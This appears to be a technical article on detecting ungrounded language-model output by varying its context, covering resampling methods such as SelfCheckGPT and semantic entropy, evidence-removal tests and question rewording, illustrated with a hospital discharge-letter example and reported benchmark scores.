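# Detecting ungrounded AI output by varying its context

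## What a context-consistency check tests

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes equally fluent text whether or not anything supports it. Researchers call the unsupported statements hallucinations. A context-consistency check tries to detect them without looking up each claim in an outside source, as some other detectors do. It varies the context and uses the change in the output as a sign of whether the original statement had support. The context is everything the model receives when it answers: instructions, question, earlier conversation, retrieved passages, and any images or other media.

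Ungrounded AI output has appeared in ordinary medical records. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that Healthwatch England, a patients' body, had found errors in AI-written consultation notes. Twenty-seven such tools are in use, and none counts as a regulated medical device. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, described a patient who agreed to AI transcription and then found that a medical letter mentioned a drug she had never taken. Such errors are uncommon per sentence. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. Clinicians marked 1.47% of them as hallucinated, about one sentence in 68, and 44% of those were serious enough to affect diagnosis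 or treatment. It would help a doctor reviewing a note to know which sentences to check.

### Grounded and factual

The word "hallucination" is too broad to be useful in a test. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) applies it to content that is factually wrong, contradicts itself, or has no reliable basis. A check that catches one of these faults can miss the others. It helps to separate whether a statement is factual, meaning true of the world, from whether it is grounded. A statement is grounded if the supplied evidence supports it or, when no evidence is supplied, if it has a reliable basis in what the model learned.

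*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction, and its Olympics examples show how one property can occur without the other. The examples are set in late 2024, a few months after the Paris Games.

- Grounded and factual: a user supplies a news report on the Paris Games, asks where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model answers Paris.
- Grounded but false: a model whose training data end in September 2023 gets the question with no report attached and answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer agrees with its training data, but the world has moved on.
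- Ungrounded but factual: a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris.
- Ungrounded and false: with no document, the model answers Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games.

Much of the literature uses another pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) define an intrinsic hallucination as an answer that the supplied context does not support, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that the model's expected knowledge does not support. Extrinsic hallucinations are harder to identify because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Even if a fact is in the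 training data, the model may not be able to reproduce it.

### The probabilities behind an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the context and the text so far, and a sampling routine picks one. The temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. The routine raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At a temperature near zero, the routine almost always picks the most likely token, so repeating a prompt gives nearly the same text.

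A token log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token. It is about −0.2 for a probability of 0.8 and −4.6 for 0.01. The probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the token log-probabilities. Dividing that sum by the number of tokens makes long and short sentences comparable. The result measures how expected the wording was. Bouke (2026) points out in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* that an unsupported sentence can be as fluent as a supported one, so this measure alone is a poor guide to support.

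Comparing two answers also requires a way to tell whether they mean the same thing. The usual tool is entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She went home on amoxicillin" entails "she went home on an antibiotic", but not the reverse. Two answers mean the same thing if each entails the other. A trained model usually checks for entailment, and it sometimes makes mistakes. Entailment can also be used to define hallucination. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions, counts as hallucination any clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails.

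Researchers mostly report the quality of a detector as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen bad output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so whoever uses the detector still has to choose the score at which it flags an output.

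### Two tests with opposite alarms

Software engineers often have to test programs whose correct output nobody can look up. One method is metamorphic testing, which checks how outputs relate to one another when the input changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to language models in two forms, neither of which needs labelled answers. An invariance test checks that the output stays the same after a change that should not affect it. A directional expectation test is for changes that should affect the output, and checks that it moves in a particular way. Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed both kinds of test fairly often. Swapping one place name for another changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases, and adding an insult such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines noticeably raised the sentiment score in 34.6%.

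Ribeiro and colleagues audited whole models, while a context-consistency check applies the same reasoning to a single answer. In an invariance test, the tester changes something irrelevant. A grounded answer should stay the same, so a different answer suggests a problem. In a dependence test, the tester removes or alters the evidence. If the answer stays the same, that suggests it didn't rest on the evidence.

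Suppose a hospital letter records that a woman of 68 came in with pneumonia, received amoxicillin and went home to finish the course. The letter also lists type 2 diabetes but names no drug for it. A model summarises the letter for her family doctor. The summary includes "She is taking amoxicillin for pneumonia", which the letter supports. It also includes "She takes metformin for her diabetes", which the letter doesn't support, although metformin is a common diabetes drug.

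The tester might begin by resampling, which means asking for several answers to the same input with some randomness in the choice of words. If the tester samples ten summaries, amoxicillin should appear in all of them, because the letter makes it by far the most probable drug to name. The letter doesn't favor any one diabetes drug in this way, so some summaries may name metformin, some gliclazide and some neither. That variation suggests the detail is ungrounded. SelfCheckGPT, an early detector, relies on such disagreement, as does semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers vary in meaning.

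Rewording the request is also an invariance test. "Summarise this letter for the family doctor" might become "Give the family doctor the main points of this letter". Amoxicillin should still appear in the output, while metformin may disappear or be replaced by another drug. The new wording must be a neutral variation, one that neither reveals nor changes the correct answer. "Which diabetes tablets is she on?" fails that condition because it presupposes that she takes some, which could lead the model to name them. Other checks deliberately add misleading context, meaning text that states or suggests a wrong answer, to test whether the model keeps its original answer.

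Removing the letter reverses the expectation. With no letter to summarise, the tester can ask a direct question, such as which antibiotic the patient received, or have a model re-score the original summary with and without the letter. Without the letter, the model has no evidence of pneumonia or amoxicillin, so the supported sentence should become much less probable. The metformin sentence came mainly from general expectations about people with diabetes, which don't depend on the letter, so its probability should change far less. Bouke scores each sentence by the difference between its likelihood with and without the context, called the likelihood gap.

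If the metformin sentence stays the same after a rewording, that is evidence that it is grounded, but if it stays the same after the letter is removed, that is evidence that it is not. A tester who confuses the two cases will build a detector that flags grounded sentences and passes ungrounded ones.

Altering the evidence is a stricter test than removing it, because the tester knows in advance what the new answer should be. If the tester replaces amoxicillin with doxycycline throughout the letter, a summary that follows the letter has to name doxycycline. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, build a detector for charts on this relation, which they call equivariance. If the tester doubles the data behind a chart, the value that a model reads from it should also double. If the tester deletes the tallest bar, the model should name the runner-up as the largest.

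### Where the inferences can fail

Invariance tests rest on the observation that supported answers tend to be stable. The converse does not follow. Metformin is a likely guess for almost any patient with type 2 diabetes, so a model may write it in all ten summaries, and the check will pass it. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) uses the term "stubborn hallucinations" for errors that a model repeats consistently. How much a stable result is worth follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

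odds that a stable sentence is ungrounded = odds before the test × (share of ungrounded sentences that are stable ÷ share of grounded sentences that are stable)

If 40% of ungrounded sentences and 95% of grounded ones stay stable, a stable result cuts the odds that a sentence is ungrounded by a little over half. If ungrounded sentences stay stable as often as grounded ones, the test provides no information. Adding more variations of the same kind may not help. Khanbayov and Kurban show that a model that misreads every chart by a fixed amount will pass the test no matter how many times the charts are redrawn with only cosmetic changes.

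In practice, the size of the gap varies a good deal. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores, including several based on agreement among samples, across four benchmarks and three models. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and a score that did well on one task could do poorly on another. Their models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to newer systems. The variation between tasks is still a reason to try a check on one's own material before relying on it.

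Dependence tests have a different weakness. If an answer survives when the source is removed, the model may have invented it or may know it from memory. Suppose the letter warns against amoxicillin for anyone allergic to penicillin, and the summary repeats the warning. The summary's sentence is grounded in the letter, but a model can also produce it from general medical knowledge, so its probability barely falls when the letter is removed, and the test flags it. Bouke found the signal weakest on short factual questions, where the scoring model can often answer from memory. The test suits details that only the source could supply, such as which medicines this patient takes.

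An invented sentence can also pass the check because it fits the letter's topic. The word "diabetes" in the letter makes metformin more probable, so removing the letter may lower the probability of the invented sentence enough for it to pass. Repetition can cause the opposite error, making a supported sentence look ungrounded. If the letter names amoxicillin in two paragraphs and the tester deletes one, the other still supports the sentence, so the sentence's probability changes little.

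Running both tests can catch more ungrounded sentences, since a metformin sentence that survives every resampling may still be flagged when the letter is removed. But neither test checks whether the letter is correct. If the hospital typed the wrong dose and the summary copies it, the dose will stay the same under rewording and become less probable without the letter, so both tests will pass a sentence that is grounded but false and possibly dangerous.

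### Choosing a check

If no evidence was supplied, there is nothing to remove, so only the invariance tests are available. The choice of test also depends heavily on what the model's supplier exposes. Resampling and rewording need only the text of the answers, but re-scoring needs token log-probabilities, which several leading hosted models do not return. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature and log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave out temperature, so testers have to resample at the default randomness. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt reported getting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from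 Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

Re-scoring can avoid this problem because, in Bouke's method, the model that scores the summary need not be the one that wrote it. A small model with downloadable weights can therefore check text from a closed model. The score then measures how much the scoring model depends on the letter, which may differ from how the writing model used it.

| What the tester varies | What a grounded answer should do | What raises the alarm | Access needed |
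|---|---|---|---|
| The random draw, with the same input (resampling) | Keep its meaning | The answers disagree | Text of several answers, with some randomness |
| Wording or surroundings (neutral variation) | Keep its meaning | The answer changes | Text, and control of the prompt |
| Added text that suggests a wrong answer (misleading context) | Hold | The answer shifts towards the suggestion | Text, and control of the prompt |
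| Evidence removed, question asked again | Change, or give way to "I can't tell" | The same answer comes back | Text, and control of the evidence |
| Evidence removed, same answer re-scored | Become much less probable | Its probability hardly moves | Token log-probabilities, from the model itself or a separate scorer |
| Evidence altered in a known way | Follow the alteration | The answer stays put or changes wrongly | Text, and evidence that the tester can edit |

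## Resampling an answer under the same context

Resampling, which leaves the context unchanged, is the simplest context-consistency check and a natural baseline for the others. Its two best-known forms are SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of an answer by how many further samples agree with it, while semantic entropy scores the set of samples as a whole.

### One answer against its samples

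The hospital letter made one antibiotic far more probable than any other but favoured no particular diabetes drug. Training data can create the same contrast when no evidence is supplied. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will usually write "footballer", but after "John Smith is a" the profession is likely to change from one sample to the next. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this into a procedure:

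1. Generate a main answer at temperature zero. This is the text to check.
2. Send the same prompt N more times at temperature 1. Manakul and colleagues used 20 samples.
3. Compare each sentence of the main answer with each sample, and score the pair from 0 (the sample agrees) to 1 (it does not).
4. Average each sentence's scores over the samples.

Suppose ten more summaries of the hospital letter all mention amoxicillin for pneumonia, but only six mention metformin for diabetes. The amoxicillin sentence scores 0 and the metformin sentence scores 0.4.

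The third step needs some way to measure agreement between texts, and Manakul and colleagues tried five:

- **BERTScore** rates the similarity of two sentences by comparing numerical representations of their words. The tester finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages these best matches and subtracts the average from 1.
- **Question answering** uses one model to write multiple-choice questions about the sentence and another to answer them, first from the main answer and then from each sample. In its simplest form, the score is the share of samples that lead to a different choice.
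- **Word counts** pool the samples with the main answer and score a sentence by its rarest word. If "metformin" turns up only once or twice in the pool, its sentence looks suspicious.
- **Entailment** relies on a trained classifier called DeBERTa. The score is the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence, divided by the combined probability of contradiction and entailment.
- **Prompting** shows a language model one sample and the sentence, and asks whether the sample supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.

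These methods can give different results for omissions. A summary that leaves out the diabetes neither entails nor contradicts the metformin sentence. The entailment score excludes the neutral probability and uses only what remains for entailment and contradiction. A prompted judge should answer "No" because the summary doesn't support the sentence, so the omission counts as disagreement. This can penalise minor details that are well grounded. If only four of ten summaries give the woman's age, the sentence stating that she is 68 scores 0.6, which is worse than the score for the invented metformin.

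### The test on GPT-3 biographies

Manakul and colleagues tested the procedure on 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people, written by GPT-3. Annotators judged 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences to be entirely hallucinated, 33.1% partly wrong and 27.0% accurate. These labels record whether a sentence is factual, which is the usual stand-in for groundedness when the model has no evidence to work from. Most of the results in this section use the same stand-in.

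Manakul and colleagues mainly measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are bad, recall is the share of bad sentences that the detector flags, and the area summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing already scores 0.73 here, because that is the proportion of bad sentences in the data. For a harder test, they set aside the passages that were hallucinated throughout and looked for entirely hallucinated sentences in the rest.

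| Method | Finding any inaccurate sentence | Finding hallucinated sentences in mixed passages | Correlation with human scores of whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.730 | 0.297 | – |
| GPT-3's own average token log-probability | 0.832 | 0.389 | 0.570 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.820 | 0.460 | 0.582 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 0.843 | 0.401 | 0.611 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 0.856 | 0.410 | 0.647 |
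| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.925 | 0.452 | 0.741 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 0.934 | 0.532 | 0.783 |

Prompting scored best on all three measures, and entailment came close on two of them with much less computation. However, the score of 0.934 makes the method look better than it is, because nearly three-quarters of the sentences were inaccurate to begin with. In the mixed passages, which are more like text someone might need to check, the best score was 0.532. GPT-3 is also several generations old, so the table is better evidence of how the methods rank than of how well they would perform on a current model.

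Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. With prompting, the score on mixed passages rose from 0.532 to 0.653 and the correlation from 0.783 to 0.859. A tester should therefore compare the answer with a reliable source if one is available, and use resampling only if there is none.

### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence, whereas semantic entropy scores the question. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*.

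The tester samples several answers and sorts them into groups that share a meaning. An answer joins a group if it and the group's first member entail each other. The entailment model reads each answer together with the question, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" can count as the same reply. An answer that fits no existing group starts a new one. The semantic entropy of an input x is then

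SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x)

where the sum runs over the meanings c, and p(c | x) is the probability that the model's answer to x has the meaning c. If the tester has token log-probabilities, p(c | x) comes from adding up the probabilities of the sampled wordings in each group and rescaling the totals to sum to one. Without them, the share of samples in each group serves instead. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy and found that it worked about as well.

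Take the question "What drug treatment, if any, does she receive for her diabetes?" and ten sampled answers based on the hospital letter. Six name metformin, three name gliclazide and one replies that the letter names no drug. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with the natural logarithm. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0 nats, and ten answers with ten different meanings have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

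Only one sample in this example gave the grounded answer. Semantic entropy correctly marks the question as unsafe, but it doesn't show which of the three answers to believe. SelfCheckGPT would do worse, because it would rate metformin as more reliable than the correct answer. If the other ten samples were split the same way, metformin would score 0.4 and the correct answer 0.9, where a higher score means less support from the other samples. Disagreement among samples is a reason to distrust an answer, but picking the majority answer is a poor way to replace it.

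Grouping by meaning matters because a model can put most of its probability on one answer but split it among several wordings. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94, and it would be the same if the second answer were "Rome". Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. A detector that treated each wording as a separate answer would raise false alarms when a correct answer has many natural phrasings.

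Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, using ten answers per question. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions asked without a source, the answers had 3.89 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the meanings reached 0.79. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied paragraph, semantic entropy reached 0.77 and counting the meanings reached 0.66.

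The *Nature* study covered 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. Farquhar and colleagues left out the source passages that came with some question sets, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. The results therefore concern facts that a model recalls from training and provide little evidence about summaries of a supplied document, for which the CoQA figure is a closer guide.

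### The errors that resampling can catch

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Resampling is designed to expose this arbitrariness. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, though the instructions were identical.

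The method misses errors that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar acknowledged in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024). The AUROC of 0.790 already reflects these misses, because the evaluation counted every wrong answer, not only the arbitrary ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, but it is the relevant figure for someone who wants to catch all errors.

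### How many samples, and how random

Studies commonly use ten samples, though some use as few as four or five. If a model expresses a particular meaning one time in ten, ten samples will miss it 35% of the time and five will miss it 59% of the time. Missed meanings make the entropy estimate too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms this for the discrete version by comparing estimates from small samples with estimates from 100. *SENECA* (2026) notes that no unbiased estimator of this kind of entropy exists in general, so the bias can't be removed completely. It does little harm if it lowers all scores alike, because the answers keep the same ranking, but a threshold chosen using ten samples may be wrong for scores computed from five.

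SelfCheckGPT works almost as well with few samples. With ChatGPT as the judge, cutting the samples from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation with human passage scores only from 0.783 to 0.765. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses token probabilities to improve estimates of semantic entropy from small sets of samples. If the model gave its answer a probability close to one, the entropy must be close to zero, so even a single sample is informative. The method also estimates the uncertainty of its result, which lets the tester take more samples for difficult prompts and fewer for easy ones. Its advantage over other estimators was greatest when samples were few. It can't be used with hosted models that don't provide token probabilities.

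The temperature needs to be high enough that unsupported answers vary between samples, but low enough that the model does not start to vary answers it would otherwise get right. Kuhn and colleagues found the best results at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and saw little sensitivity to the sampling scheme. More recent tests also suggest that the exact value has a limited effect on detection. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports results for a small Llama model on TriviaQA at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.862 and then 0.874, while semantic entropy's went from 0.816 to 0.826 and back to 0.821. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) covers a wider range, from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally left fewer questions with all samples in a single group, but detection did not consistently improve, and the best setting depended on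 the dataset.

Lowering the temperature can make more wrong answers look certain. *HACK* (2025) found even more of these answers when sampling from Mistral models at 0.5 instead of 1. Some hosted models have a fixed temperature that the tester can't change. The results above, which varied little with temperature, suggest that this matters little, although they come from open models.

### Deciding whether two answers agree

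Every version of resampling depends on judging whether two texts mean the same thing, so errors in that judgement affect the score. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment classifier against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues preferred to prompt GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

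Even a judge that applies the two-way rule correctly can give an unhelpful result. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers fell into separate groups and semantic entropy flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. For their work on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would group the BSkyB answers together, but it can also group answers that contradict each other. If "1998" comes first and represents the group, both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" can join it, because each is compatible with "1998". How strict the rule should be depends on how much precision the reader needs, since someone writing a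 history quiz may need only the year while someone filling a prescription needs the exact dose.

Languages other than English may need a different way of comparing answers. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. For semantic entropy, they replaced entailment with a multilingual model that turns each answer into a list of numbers, and grouped answers whose lists were sufficiently similar. The language models answered much less accurately outside English, but the detectors' performance fell less. On questions about capital cities, the change in accuracy between English and Bengali was about six times the change in SelfCheckGPT's AUROC and about five times the change in semantic entropy's. Classifiers that use the models' internal states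 beat both methods in every language, but they required labelled training examples and access that hosted models do not give.

The signal can reverse in very small models. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, took five samples per question from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Cherif attributes this to the models converging on common misconceptions when they were wrong and varying their phrasing more when they were right. The result is tentative because the study used only 50 questions in each of three subject areas.

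### Splitting long answers into claims

Long answers are harder to check by resampling than one-line answers. "She is taking amoxicillin for pneumonia and metformin for diabetes" is half grounded, and a single score for the sentence doesn't show which half. Whole passages are harder still, because two accurate biographies of the same person may include different facts in a different order. Resampling only the next sentence doesn't help much either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that one sample might turn to the person's family and another to their profession, which shows uncertainty about what to mention next rather than about the facts.

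The usual remedy is to split the answer into claims, each stating one fact, and to check the claims separately. A language model splits the answer, but it often leaves more than one fact in a claim. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) therefore runs the splitting step twice, the second time on the output of the first. *IUQ* (2026) gives the example of "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", which a model may return as one claim although it contains a date and a place. *IUQ* therefore uses several questions about each claim, so that at least one is likely to cover each fact.

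The simplest way to score a claim follows SelfCheckGPT. *DECK* (2026) defines a claim's consistency as the share of samples that contain the claim or entail it, but leaves open how to match claims reliably when the samples reword or reorder the content. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the matching problem by turning each claim back into questions:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the passage.
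2. For each claim, a model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer, without giving away the specific facts in it.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible, with the passage up to that point as context.
4. The tester computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim. If more than half of the answers are refusals such as "unknown", the entropy counts as maximal.
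5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

The procedure produces 18 new answers for each claim. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 150 claims, 45 of them false, from biographies of 21 people that GPT-4 wrote. It separated true from false claims better than either asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true or asking it to judge the claim alongside the alternative answers.

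Most of the procedure's errors came from the second step, because the questions sometimes didn't address the point of the claim. A question can also assume too much. For example, "Which diabetes tablets is she on?" assumes that she takes diabetes tablets. If the model answers "metformin" all three times, the claim will pass, even if summaries written from scratch differed on it.

Splitting sentences into single claims seems worthwhile. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that the best AUROC scores were considerably higher for single claims than for sentences, and that removing the doubtful claims made the remaining text much more accurate. Each sentence yielded about five claims on average, so splitting requires proportionally more comparisons.

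Splitting only the sentences likely to benefit takes less computation than splitting every sentence. *AGSC* (2026) reports that the entailment model labeled 40 to 70% of the sentences in long answers "neutral". Some of these sentences are irrelevant to the text they are compared with, while others mix supported and doubtful facts. The method uses the gap between the probabilities of entailment and contradiction to tell the two apart, and splits only the sentences that look uncertain.

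### Sampling what comes next

All of these methods sample alternatives to the text being tested. A recent extension keeps the text and samples continuations of it. The company NAVER Cloud describes this approach in *Hallucinations leave a trace* (2026), a post about the ACL 2026 conference paper *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025). The method relies on the tendency of one error to lead to more. For example, if an article states that the Moon left Earth's orbit in 1969, a model that continues the article may well add that artificial satellites have since taken over the Moon's role in stabilising the planet's rotation. In the GPT-3 biographies, a hallucinated sentence was more likely than an accurate one to be followed by further hallucinations.

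The tester gives a separate model, the detector, the original question, the preceding text and the sentence under test, and asks it for the next sentence. In the main experiments, the detector wrote four continuations. The tester adds each continuation to the prompt of an existing check as extra context, then averages the verdicts. The detector does all the sampling, so the tester doesn't need to know which model wrote the text and can check blog posts and articles of unknown origin.

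The paper tests the effect of adding the continuations to three checks. In the first, the detector is asked whether the sentence is accurate. The second is SelfCheckGPT with four samples. In the third, self-contradiction, the detector writes the same sentence again, and the two versions are checked for conflict. The table gives the average AUROC over six datasets, before and after adding the continuations.

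| Detector | Direct question | SelfCheckGPT | Self-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.689 → 0.711 | 0.735 → 0.748 | 0.657 → 0.708 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 0.599 → 0.632 | 0.694 → 0.724 | 0.654 → 0.677 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.674 → 0.694 | 0.667 → 0.673 | 0.549 → 0.608 |

Every average rose, by between 0.006 and 0.059, and the weakest check gained the most. A few individual results fell, such as SelfCheckGPT's with Qwen as the detector, which dropped from 0.874 to 0.859 on a set of single true and false sentences. Sampling more continuations or looking several sentences ahead generally helped further. Continuations are also short. On one dataset, LLaMA used about 43 tokens per continuation, compared with 318 for each full alternative that SelfCheckGPT needs.

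The labels make these gains harder to interpret. Four of the six datasets count a sentence as hallucinated if it contradicts a second sampled version, even though the second version may be the wrong one. These labels partly define error as disagreement between samples, so they favour any method that looks for disagreement. On the two datasets with labels based on fact, the continuations still helped in most cases, but SelfCheckGPT's results ranged from a loss of 0.015 to a gain of 0.090.

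Using a separate detector also changes what resampling measures. In the original SelfCheckGPT experiment, GPT-3 wrote both the biographies and the samples, so disagreement reflected GPT-3's uncertainty. When a smaller model supplies the samples, disagreement may only mean that the smaller model lacks information about the person. On the GPT-3 biographies, SelfCheckGPT with Qwen as the detector scored 0.517, hardly better than guessing, and the continuations did not change that score.

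Poor continuations are one likely reason. Qwen often produced generic repetitions such as "Sure!", which carry no information about the sentence before them. A continuation can also mislead, because the detector may follow an accurate sentence with something it made up. Telling the detector to use continuations only where relevant raised Qwen's average on the direct question from 0.694 to 0.708, but made little difference to the other two models. If the whole article is available, the tester can use the actual next sentences, which worked better than sampled ones.

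## Changing the context without changing the question

A model can give the same wrong answer every time it sees one wording of a question, then answer correctly when the wording changes. Resampling can't reveal this because it repeats the same wording. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that was asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" and answered that it is not, because it is divisible by 7 and 13. In three further samples the model also answered that 3691 is not prime, though in one it gave the factors as 7 and 19. The number is prime, and the model answered correctly when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" or "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?"

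A tester can look for such errors by rewording the question or by adding irrelevant text on the same topic. Both variations are neutral, so a change in the answer is a warning sign. Most of the studies below again judge answers by their factual accuracy.

### Asking equivalent questions

The SAC3 procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes ten questions that mean the same as the original.
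2. A language model compares each new question with the original and discards any that differ in meaning.
3. The model under test answers each remaining question once.
4. A judge model decides whether each new question and answer, taken together, match the original question and answer. The score is the share that don't match.

The judge needs to see the questions because a rewording can reverse the reply. "No" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "Yes" to "Does 3691 have a factor other than 1 and itself?"

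Zhang and colleagues also asked a second model the original question and its rewordings, and added that model's rate of disagreement to the score. A second model can expose an error that the first repeats under every wording, as long as it doesn't make the same mistake.

The more realistic tests used GPT-3.5's own answers to 250 questions each from the HotpotQA and Natural Questions datasets. Zhang and colleagues labelled the answers by hand. The table gives the AUROC of each check.

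| Check | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the original question | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Rewording the question | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Second model only (Guanaco, 33 billion parameters) | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rewording plus second model | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Resampling and rewording each used ten answers from GPT-3.5, so the gain of about 0.07 did not come from using more answers. The second model helped on HotpotQA, where it answered better than GPT-3.5, but added nothing to rewording on Natural Questions.

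Zhang and colleagues also report much higher scores on two sets of 500 yes/no questions. Rewording raised the AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994 on questions about prime numbers, and from 0.561 to 0.997 on questions about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. These scores are weak evidence of how the method performs in ordinary use, because the correct answer was "yes" to every prime question and "no" to every senator question, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the false answers themselves. A model that said "yes" to every reworded question about primes would therefore have earned a perfect score even if it couldn't recognise a prime.

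The senator results also depended heavily on the model. On a set containing only false answers, rewording caught 97.0% with GPT-3.5 but 61.6% with GPT-4. The second models refused to answer many of the senator questions, and on their own they caught only 21.0% (Falcon) and 45.6% (Guanaco) of the false answers.

### When a rewording changes the question

A changed answer counts against the original answer only if both wordings of the question mean the same thing. For example, a paraphrasing model might turn the question "What drug treatment, if any, does she receive for her diabetes?" about the hospital letter into "What should she take for her diabetes?" A careful model could answer the original question with "the letter names no drug" and the new one with "metformin", because the new one is a request for advice. The check would then flag a grounded answer, a problem known as drift of meaning.

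Paraphrases that vary the wording more tend to drift further from the original meaning. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had several models paraphrase questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions. DeepSeek-V3 then judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, varied the wording a lot but kept the meaning only 64.7% of the time. Qwen3-8B kept it 98.7% of the time, but many of its paraphrases were nearly copies, which test very little. DeepSeek-V3 also varied the wording and kept the meaning 96.4% of the time, though it was judging its own paraphrases. The instructions asked for confusing phrasing, so a plainer request might cause less drift.

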